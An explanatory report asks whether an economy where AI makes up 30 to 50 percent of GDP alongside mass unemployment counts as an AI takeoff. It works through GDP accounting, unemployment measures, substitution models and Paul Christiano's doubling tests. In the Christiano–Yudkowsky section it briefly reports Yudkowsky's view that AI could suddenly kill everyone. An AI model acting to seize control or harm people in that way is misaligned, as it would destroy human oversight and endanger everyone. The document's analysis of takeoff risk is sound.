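# Would an economy with AI at 30 to 50 percent of GDP and mass unemployment count as an AI takeoff?

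## What the scenario says and what "takeoff" can mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has small effects on the world to AI that has overwhelming ones. AI risk researchers and some economists use the term, but they disagree on how to measure the transition. Some look at the growth of the world economy and others at the tasks machines can do. They care about its speed because a fast transition leaves little time to notice a danger and act on it, and makes it more likely that one company or country gets far ahead.

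In this scenario, AI accounts for 30 to 50 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year), and 30 to 50 percent of the workforce is unemployed. Whether this economy has gone through a takeoff depends first on what the two percentages mean and then on how "takeoff" is defined. Each percentage fits several quite different economies, and the scenario includes no date for either.

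### What AI's share of GDP could mean

AI companies' revenue is the easiest quantity to find, but it counts some money more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of a report by the research group Exponential View, gives an example. A customer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding assistant. Cursor's maker passes about $60 of that to Anthropic or OpenAI for using their models, and the model company passes about $30 to a cloud provider for computing power.

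| Firm | Sales | Paid to the next firm | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the coding assistant | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model company | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | – | $30 |
| Total | $190 | | $100 |

The sales add up to $190, though the customer spent only $100. GDP is the sum of value added, which is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and here that comes to $100. An AI industry with this structure could have sales equal to 57 percent of GDP while producing 30 percent of it.

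Chips complicate the sum further because data-centre owners buy them as equipment, which national accountants record as investment, separately from sales of AI services. In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI, while Nvidia alone took in $81.6 billion for its chips, according to the Exponential View figures that DeLong reproduces in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Including Nvidia's sales in "the AI economy" makes the total more than three times as large.

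AI companies' revenue can also understate AI's share of GDP. If a bank replaces its clerks with a model it runs on its own machines, it buys nothing from an AI company, and the value of the work is counted in the bank's profits.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure AI's value added directly. They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stands on one island, which imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is its final output less its imports. For the United States in 2025, they count $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of computing used to train models, which they treat as investment, then subtract about $23 billion for power and labour, leaving roughly $250 billion. The estimate is rough because they lack data on how companies divide their computing between training models and running them, and so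 assume an equal split. No official series could replace this estimate, because AI spending is spread across cloud computing, software and professional services, and firms buy most of it as an input to something else.

Value added also overstates what AI's owners earn, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years and owners profit only after covering the cost of replacing them. The Exponential View report estimates depreciation on AI equipment and buildings at about $111 billion for 2026, which is large relative to the industry's revenue in the low hundreds of billions. So AI could produce 40 percent of GDP while its owners receive considerably less than 40 percent of national income.

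AI's share of GDP *growth* has little to do with the scenario, because a small, fast-growing industry can easily supply a large part of a year's growth. By that measure, AI may already have reached 30 to 50 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) credits the tech sector with 0.5 percentage points of annualized US growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 points in the second. GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, so tech supplied 1.2 points out of a net 3.2, or nearly 40 percent. Tech is a wider category than AI, and estimates for AI alone vary. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 points to growth in 2025 as officially measured. White House economists, in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, calculate that such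 investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of that year.

The same White House chapter lists forecasts of how far AI will raise the *level* of GDP above what it would otherwise have been. They range from about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. The top of that range comes close to the scenario in one sense. If AI makes an economy 45 percent larger, 31 percent of its output (45 out of 145) is due to AI, regardless of who receives the income.

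Finally, people sometimes mean the share of *tasks* that AI performs. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might automate the economy, weights each cognitive task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A large share of tasks on that measure doesn't necessarily mean a large share of GDP, because GDP measures what buyers pay, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year. They estimate that the dollar value of US AI production grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, while its quality-adjusted volume grew nearly 24-fold. They think the fall in price may slow or reverse once AI competes with human workers and no longer mainly with last year's AI, which is the situation the scenario describes. If so, AI's share of tasks and its share of GDP would become more similar.

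Value added fits the scenario best because the claim is about what AI produces, not what AI companies sell. From here on, "AI's share of GDP" means the share of value added that comes from AI.

### AI's share in late 2026

US GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, and world GDP at market exchange rates is about $120 trillion. AI's 30 to 50 percent share would therefore be roughly $9 to $15 trillion a year if the scenario covers only the United States, or $36 to $60 trillion if it covers the world. Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $250 billion for 2025 is about 0.8 percent of US GDP.

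A lower, more widely circulated figure comes from Azeem Azhar and his colleagues at Exponential View, who put generative AI revenue in mid-2026 at 0.42 percent of US GDP, as The AI Daily Brief reported in *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026). The whole information technology sector stands at 9.4 percent. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azhar gives the underlying revenue as $110 billion over the twelve months to June 2026, or $175 billion a year at June's pace. His team removed double counting by modelling what each layer of the industry pays to the one below, and left out chip sales. The count covers the world outside China, so the 0.42 percent compares nearly global revenue with one country's output and isn't strictly a share of US GDP. AI's share of *world* output would be lower. The 0.42 percent also doesn't match either dollar total exactly, since $110 billion is about 0.35 percent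 of a $31 trillion GDP and $175 billion is about 0.56 percent.

Other estimates differ far more. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four published in 2025, ranging from $37 billion for US companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide, a forecast by the research firm Gartner. Even the largest is only a little over 1 percent of world GDP.

The newest figures are for the two largest sellers of AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion a year as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives a run rate near $50 billion for OpenAI.

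According to the technology analyst Evans (2026), Anthropic's run rate is its revenue from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13, so it exceeds reported revenue while the company is growing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. You and Bye point out in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't simply be added together, because when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the part it receives. They estimate that the whole generative AI market is about $200 billion a year and call that about a thousandth of the world economy, though it is closer to a six-hundredth at market exchange rates.

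The two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. But Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

### Unemployment, and the people it leaves out

The US unemployment rate in November 2026 was 4.0 percent, or about 6.9 million people in a labour force of 170.5 million. In the scenario, 51 to 85 million people in a labour force of that size would be unemployed. Even the low end of that range would be a higher unemployment rate than any in the American record. The usual estimate for 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, is about 25 percent, and the rate reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020.

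Some people ask a milder version of the question, in which AI has the same share of GDP but unemployment is only "high". That could mean 12 or 15 percent, which the United States has seen for reasons unrelated to AI. Even 30 percent unemployment would be weak evidence of an AI takeoff on its own, because South Africa's official rate has been above that for most of the 2020s without one.

The official unemployment rate can also understate job losses, because statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are available for work and actively looking for it. Those who give up looking leave the labour force, and the rate falls. If 40 people in a fully employed workforce of 100 lose their jobs to AI, 60 still have work, however many of the 40 keep looking. But the unemployment rate is 40 percent if all 40 keep looking, 25 percent (20 out of 80) if 20 give up, and less than 8 percent (5 out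 of 65) if 35 give up.

A mild version of this happened in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Economists said retirements and tighter immigration were likely reasons for the departures. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7 percent. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that only 328,000 of the people who had stopped looking were "discouraged workers", who believe no jobs are available to them.

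Labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have work or are looking for it, falls when displaced people stop looking. It was 61.8 percent in November. It misses displaced people who keep looking, so the unemployment rate is needed too. Together the two give the share of people who have work, which was about 59 percent. If 30 to 50 percent of the workforce had no job, that share would fall to between 43 and 31 percent, whether or not the jobless kept looking.

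The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, would reflect lower pay and shorter hours among people who keep their jobs, which a head count misses. In the United States it is between 50 and 60 percent, depending on how statisticians treat the self-employed. Suppose it is 55 percent, that AI comes to produce 40 percent of GDP with almost no wages paid for that output, and that the rest of the economy divides its income as before. The labour share then falls to 33 percent (0.6 × 55). A fall of that size would be hard to miss even if the official unemployment rate stayed at 8 percent. The labour share can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms, so a fall is better evidence that workers are losing ground than that AI is the cause.

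### A level, a rate, or a length of time

Published definitions of takeoff use different kinds of facts, and Davidson's report includes all the main kinds. He counts AI's economic impact as significant once AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP, which is a level. He calls the impact transformative if, for example, economic growth becomes about ten times faster, which is a rate. He measures the speed of takeoff as the time between two points, either from 5 percent annual growth to 20 percent, or from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

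The scenario consists of two levels, so as it stands it could only meet tests of the first kind. It may not pass the $5 trillion test, even with $9 trillion or more of AI output in the United States alone, because the test measures how much AI adds to GDP. If AI takes over $9 trillion of work that people used to do, and those people find nothing else to do, GDP stays the same and AI has added nothing. AI adds the full $9 trillion only if they all move to new work that is just as valuable. With 30 to 50 percent of the workforce idle, the amount added could be much closer to zero than to $9 trillion. Even a clear pass would not settle much, because Davidson uses the $5 trillion mark as a possible starting point for takeoff.

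Calculating a growth rate requires figures from two dates. Two countries could both reach 2050 with AI at 40 percent of GDP and 40 percent of the workforce unemployed, though AI's share was still 1 percent in 2047 in the first country, and in the second it passed 1 percent in 2027 and rose slowly for 23 years. Their 2050 figures would be the same, but most writers would call the first country's change a takeoff, while the second may never have had a year of unusual growth.

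Definitions based on elapsed time have the same difficulty, and adding dates to the scenario wouldn't always resolve it. Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI's impact from the takeoff of its capabilities, and the scenario describes only impact. Regulation or caution could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades, so AI's share of GDP could climb slowly long after AI became able to do the work. If we knew the starting date and what happened to the human part of the economy, we could calculate a rate of growth from the two percentages, but not when AI became able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, or all of them.

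## How much growth the two percentages imply

To turn the two percentages into a growth rate, we need to know how much the people who still have jobs produce. The simplest assumption is that each of them produces as much as before. The formula based on this assumption and all calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

Suppose an economy without AI has an output of 1. A share u of its workers lose their work to AI and find nothing else, and AI ends up producing a share s of output. The remaining workers produce 1 − u, and this is everything AI doesn't produce, or a share 1 − s of the new total. Therefore:

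output = (1 − u) / (1 − s)

Suppose 40 percent of workers lose their jobs and the rest produce as much as before, which is 60 percent of the original output. If AI produces half of the new total, that total is 1.2 times the original output.

| AI's share of output | Nobody out of work | 30% out of work | 40% out of work | 50% out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
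| 40% | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

When the two percentages are equal, output stays at 1, because AI produces exactly as much as the unemployed used to produce. The highest output within the scenario is 1.4, and output would double only if nobody were out of work.

The yearly growth rate depends on how long the change takes.

| Output compared with no AI | Over 4 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
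|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 18.9% a year | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 1.4 | 8.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.71 | −8.1% | −3.3% | −1.1% |

These rates come on top of ordinary growth. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones. Including that growth, a rise to 1.4 means the economy grows by about 11 percent a year if the rise takes four years, and about 3 percent if it takes thirty. With a fall to 0.71 over thirty years, the economy would still grow by about 0.9 percent a year. Even the fastest of these cases with mass unemployment falls short of a doubling of output in four years, the standard that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses for takeoff.

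The two percentages fit decades of stagnation, slightly faster growth than usual, or a short boom, depending on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly.

### When AI's output gets cheaper

The result of 0.71 seems odd because AI produces only 0.21 in place of workers who used to produce 0.5, and few companies would replace their staff with a machine that produces less than half as much. They might well use one that does the same work for less than half the price, which would give the same percentages. But then the economy would produce as many goods and services as before, and only their price would change. To tell the two cases apart, we have to drop the assumption that prices stay fixed.

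The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, often become a smaller part of GDP. Their products get cheaper and people buy more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower price. A growing share of spending goes to things that still take as much labour as before, such as haircuts. Economists call this the cost disease, and Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

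The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to what has become cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, when the relative price of something falls by 1 percent, buyers buy only about 0.5 percent more of it relative to other things, so its share of spending falls. At an elasticity of 1 the share stays the same, and above 1 it rises.

Economists often assume that this elasticity, written σ, is the same for all tasks and at all prices. They call such an economy a CES economy, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share w of spending, and its cost falls to a fraction c of what it was, while the cost of everything else stays the same. Then:

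new share of spending = w × c^(1−σ) / [w × c^(1−σ) + 1 − w]

average cost of output = [w × c^(1−σ) + 1 − w]^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose half of all tasks become ten times cheaper, so w is 0.5 and c is 0.1. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, c^(1−σ) is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. The cheaper tasks' share of spending falls from 50 percent to 24 percent. The average cost of output falls to 43 percent of its original level, so the same resources produce 2.3 times as much.

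| Elasticity | Cheap tasks' share of spending | Output per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 times |

(At exactly 1 the cost formula doesn't work, and average cost is c^w instead.)

A low share of GDP can therefore go with large growth. At an elasticity of 0.5, if those tasks become a hundred times cheaper, their share falls to 9 percent while output per unit of cost rises 3.3-fold. It can rise at most fourfold, however cheap those tasks become, because the other half of the work still has to be done at the old cost.

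Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so Jones argues that even free software would add only modestly to output. Conversable Economist also reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 percent. That is far below the 2.3 times above. A CES economy also gives 19 percent if AI's half of the work becomes free and unlimited, the elasticity is 0.2, and none of the displaced people move to other tasks. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, output doubles. In both CES cases, AI does half the work and half the workforce is idle, but AI's share of GDP is zero.

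### The same percentages with falling prices

Falling prices also change what the two percentages imply about growth. The formula (1 − u)/(1 − s) measures AI's output by its cost relative to human work. To find how much the economy produces, we have to divide the result by the average cost of output.

The case where AI has 40 percent of GDP and 40 percent of workers are unemployed gave an output of 1.0. Now suppose that AI does its tasks at a tenth of the human cost and that the elasticity is 0.5. At that cost, AI must take over tasks that used to account for 68 percent of spending to reach a 40 percent share. The average cost of output falls to 0.29, and output is about 3.5 times what it was. AI produces almost six times as much in its tasks as people once did. Out of every 100 workers, 68 lose their old tasks, and 28 of those find work among the tasks that AI can't do.

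A 3.5-fold rise requires annual growth of about 37 percent over four years, 13 percent over ten, or 4 percent over thirty. With fixed prices, the same two percentages implied no growth from AI. At an elasticity of 2, AI could reach 40 percent of spending by doing only about 6 percent of the original tasks, and output would rise to about 1.6 times its original level.

The larger numbers depend on sellers passing AI's lower costs on to buyers. If they charge almost as much as a human worker would, buyers have little reason to use more AI, and output stays close to 1.0.

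Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to costs by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 but note that some published estimates are above 1.

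Computers are a useful precedent. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern. But computers mostly did only parts of jobs. An AI system that can do a whole job competes with the worker more directly, so the elasticity could be higher for AI.

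### Whether AI's share would stay at 30 to 50 percent

When the elasticity is below 1, AI's share of GDP rises as AI takes over more tasks and falls as its work in the tasks it already does gets cheaper. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of GDP levels off at about a third, and labour still earns about two-thirds of income, even though people eventually do almost none of the tasks. This would match the scenario's share for AI but without any unemployment, because everyone in the model finds work in the few tasks left.

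In other models, AI's share keeps rising. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data, and automation can spread quickly enough to outweigh the cost disease, so capital's share grows even when tasks are poor substitutes. Restrepo assumes that growing computing power eventually automates every task that could hold the economy back. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of GDP approaches zero.

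An economy where AI accounts for 40 percent of GDP could be near its final state or halfway to a state where AI produces almost everything. The speed of growth would help tell these two cases apart, since Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### New jobs, and what the remaining workers produce

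The scenario gives the share of people without work, which can be much smaller than the share who lost their old jobs. Suppose AI displaces 50 of 100 workers, and 20 of those displaced find new jobs where they produce half as much as before. Unemployment is then 30 percent. With AI at half of output, the formula gives 1.4, but the true figure is 1.2 because the people in new jobs add 0.1 instead of 0.2.

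New jobs also affect who gets the income. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 percent if new tasks fully replace the lost ones. Total output hardly differs between the two cases because, in the model, people are as productive in the new tasks as machines are in the old ones.

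The people who keep their jobs may also produce more than before, which would raise total output in proportion. If AI accounts for 30 percent of output and half the workforce is idle, the remaining workers must each produce 40 percent more on average to keep the economy from shrinking. Some of that increase could come from AI tools, and some from the offices, vehicles and machines that displaced workers leave behind. In a standard model where labour earns 60 percent of income, 60 workers using the equipment of 100 produce 74 percent of the old output. If AI accounts for 40 percent of GDP, total output is then 1.23 times its old level, instead of unchanged. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some equipment, such as a van, needs its own operator and would sit unused.

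The implied growth also depends on which workers lose their jobs. If AI mainly replaces well-paid office workers, those who remain produce less than the earlier average. Suppose 40 percent of workers lose their jobs, and they used to produce 30 percent more than the average worker. The remaining workers then produce 48 percent of the original output. With AI at 40 percent of GDP, total output falls to 80 percent of its original level.

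### Lost demand

People without wages buy less, and companies don't produce what they can't sell. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. After machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so output settles at 200 items, though the machines could produce 10,000.

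He then gives a numerical example. Workers spend 90 percent of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 percent. Spending that doesn't depend on income starts at 38 in an economy with a GDP of 100. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and lower prices raise that spending only to 40, GDP falls by almost 48 percent.

The scenario implies a smaller fall in the labour share than Imas assumes. With AI at 40 percent of GDP and almost no wages paid for its output, labour's share falls from 60 to 36 percent. With Imas's other numbers, GDP falls by 27 percent. To prevent that, the spending that doesn't depend on income would have to rise from 38 to about 55.

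Imas thinks an actual contraction is unlikely. His example assumes that owners' savings never become investment, that people run out of things to want, and that governments don't respond. He expects weaker demand to slow AI-driven growth without reversing it, and he suggests a public fund that gives everyone a share of the income from capital. His first assumption matters a lot, because owners who spend their savings on data centres also create demand. But by his calculation, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep GDP at 100 after labour's share fell to 5 percent.

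GDP can also keep growing while most people's incomes fall. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) calls the gap between output growth and labour income growth "Ghost GDP". When that gap is wide, GDP and company profits can look healthy even as the part of the economy that depends on wages shrinks.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses much of what they get for free. If a family cancels a weekly maths tutor because a free AI system teaches just as well, GDP falls by the tutor's fee even though the child learns as much as before. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an attempted fix, GDP-B, which adds an estimate of the benefit people get from new and free goods. Researchers estimate this benefit with online experiments that offer people choices about digital goods.

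Paid work is hard to measure too. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's argument that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time. In the example where falling prices raised output 3.5-fold, statisticians who missed the fall in AI's price would report no growth from AI.

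Health may be the largest omission from GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give people decades of extra healthy life. That could matter more to them than any change in GDP. Coey (2025) makes the related point that the cost disease can hold down overall growth while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. Slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI's effects are small.

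GDP also depends on where production happens. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* finds that the 2025 boom in AI investment added less to US GDP than the spending suggests, because much of the hardware came from abroad. Similarly, a country that imports its AI services could lose 40 percent of its jobs to AI while the AI's output counted towards another country's GDP. Its AI share would be close to zero, and its output would fall to 0.6 of its earlier level if the remaining workers produced as much as before. The country selling the AI might get half its GDP from AI and have hardly any unemployment.

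## Christiano's tests: doubling times and AI's economic impact before explosive growth

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses only the growth of gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. A takeoff is slow if gross world product doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. It is fast if the first one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. Christiano expects a slow takeoff to show the same pattern at other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

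Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than 20 years to double. So even a slow takeoff requires growth at about six times the current rate, followed by a year in which the world economy doubles. Both slow and fast takeoffs include that year, and people who expect one or the other disagree about what happens before it.

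### Why a four-year doubling might come first

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a technology before a good one, and he argues that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would still have most of its impact. He thinks AI that can make the economy grow by 50 percent a year will probably arrive years before AI that can make it grow by 100 percent. The most powerful systems would then appear in a world that earlier AI had already changed a great deal.

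In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the second step. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain machinery that humans have but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the environment. Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI for it. Yudkowsky thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce many abilities at once. He also expects regulation and slow institutions to limit what weaker AI can do. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would change little, because design isn't what delays vaccines.

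Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, AI will never have time to take over a third of the world's production. An economy with AI at 30 to 50 percent of GDP would therefore count against his view, even if its GDP had stayed on trend.

### Historical precedents and forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output since prehistory for past fast takeoffs, meaning any doubling that took n years when no earlier doubling had taken 4n years or less. He describes the search in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI.

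He found two cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably hadn't doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify, but output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to AD 1200.

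The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list because growth rose gradually. Each doubling of output followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long, which is what Christiano means by slow.

The oldest figures are weak because they appear to rest mostly on population estimates and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano originally thought a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. He accepted that this was wrong, but suspects better data will make the two early jumps look less sudden.

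Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus leaned slightly towards a slow takeoff. In April 2025, the 221 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) put the chance of a slow takeoff at 57 percent. WilliamKiely's related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), asks only whether any four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and in October 2025 forecasters put the chance of that at 43 percent. A slow takeoff before 2050 would require such a doubling, so it can't be more likely than the doubling itself. Either the two groups of forecasters disagree, or those who gave 57 percent assumed that explosive growth will come at some point.

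### AI output that triples every year

Slow technical progress could still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI might improve steadily for years but remain a tiny part of the economy, with almost no visible effect on GDP, until shortly before it transforms everything.

Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. If AI output is a this year, total output is 1 + a now and 1 + 3a next year. The economy doubles in that year if:

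1 + 3a = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1

The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as people do, or 50 percent of output. Total output then goes from 2 to 4.

Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and its share was about 1.2 percent. Total output rises from 1.012 to 2 over those four years, or 1.98-fold, just short of doubling. The four-year doubling finishes about eight days after the one-year doubling begins. If human output also grew at an ordinary 2 percent a year, the total would rise 2.1-fold and the takeoff would be slow. A takeoff in which AI output triples every year is therefore very close to the line between slow and fast.

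If AI output is multiplied by g each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI's share reaches 1/(g − 1).

| AI output multiplied each year by | AI's share when the first one-year doubling starts | Rise in total output over the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | never starts | – | – |
| 2.5 | 67% | 2.85-fold | slow |
| 3 | 50% | 1.98-fold | borderline |
| 4 | 33% | 1.50-fold | fast |
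| 10 | 11% | 1.12-fold | fast |

If AI output triples every year, AI's share of GDP rises from 30 to 50 percent in about nine months, and the one-year doubling of total output begins when the share reaches 50 percent. Total output grows by 25 percent in the year before AI reaches a 30 percent share, and by 50 percent in the year before it reaches half. In this model, an economy with an AI share of 40 percent is only months away from explosive growth. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling starts at a share of 11 percent and is still under way when AI reaches 30 percent about six months later.

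If AI output instead grows by 30 percent a year, AI takes more than 17 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of output, and about three years to go from 30 to 50 percent. When its share is 50 percent, the whole economy is growing by 15 percent a year. The first four-year doubling begins when AI's share is about 54 percent, just above the scenario's range. The economy never doubles in a single year, because it can't grow faster than AI output, its fastest-growing part.

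An economy with a 40 percent AI share can thus be a few months from explosive growth or never reach it. AI's share a year earlier would help to tell the two cases apart. It would have been about 18 percent if AI's output had tripled over the year, and about 34 percent if that output had grown by 30 percent.

### Adding unemployment to the model

In Christiano's model, everyone keeps working. The scenario instead leaves 30 to 50 percent of the workforce idle, which makes a fast takeoff more likely by his definition.

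Suppose half of all workers lose their jobs over four years, while AI output grows from almost nothing to match that of the remaining workers. Human output falls from 1 to 0.5 and AI output rises to 0.5, so total output is about the same as at the start. If AI output then triples again within a year and the remaining workers keep their jobs, total output rises from 1 to 2. The economy has doubled in one year after four years without growth, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI had already displaced half of all workers.

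Falling prices could produce the opposite result. In the earlier example where both percentages were 40 and AI did its work at a tenth of the human cost, output was 3.5 times what it would have been without AI. If that rise happened at a steady pace over about seven years or less, output would double within four years. If explosive growth followed, this would count as a slow takeoff.

Christiano's definition is also about world output, and the United States produces only about a quarter of it. If US output became 3.5 times as large and nothing changed elsewhere, world output would rise by about 65 percent. A scenario confined to the United States can't meet the four-year standard unless US output becomes nearly five times as large.

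### What would slow or speed up growth

Christiano thinks several things will make takeoff slower than in his model. The most important is that people and AI complement each other, so they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Even slight complementarity makes a large difference. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, making them good but imperfect substitutes, and AI output still triples every year, total output rises about fourfold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. A slow takeoff requires only a twofold rise. Another participant in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

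The need for capital also slows AI progress, since research requires new computers and large training runs, and doubling the labour doesn't double the research. Recent growth in AI comes partly from rapid increases in investment, which are harder to sustain once investment is large.

AI research, however, could cause explosive growth to begin while AI is still a small part of the economy. Only a small minority of people work on improving AI, but a large share of AI labour might go into it. Christiano argues that if half of it did, progress would speed up noticeably once AI matched millions of workers, long before it matched billions. He also doubts that a large fraction of GDP will go to AI companies before AI becomes transformative, because prices and wages adjust slowly. If he is right, the scenario would come about only after explosive growth had started, unless much of AI's output was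 not counted as AI companies' revenue.

These considerations partly depend on how much AI research is worth compared with other work. Christiano expects that some reasonable ways of valuing output will show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. He first put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent, then raised it to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly because of borderline cases.

Recent revenue growth is mostly on the fast side of that line. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold in 2025 and Anthropic's grew about ninefold. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. But Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the dollar value of US AI production grew only 2.4-fold in 2025, which is on the slow side. Fast growth would also have to last for years. If AI output started at $200 billion a year and tripled annually, it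 would take almost six years to reach $120 trillion, the current size of the world economy.

### AI's economic impact before explosive growth

Christiano later proposed a second test, which people can apply before growth in total output becomes unusual. It measures how large AI's yearly economic impact becomes before AI is powerful enough to double world output every year. He calls growth from that point on explosive, a higher bar than the more common threshold of 30 percent a year.

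If takeoff is slow, Christiano expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before explosive growth. If it is fast, the figure could be anywhere from $10 million, which a few people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. He suggests that the cost of running AI might be a better measure than revenue, because revenue depends on whether a transaction takes place within one company or between two.

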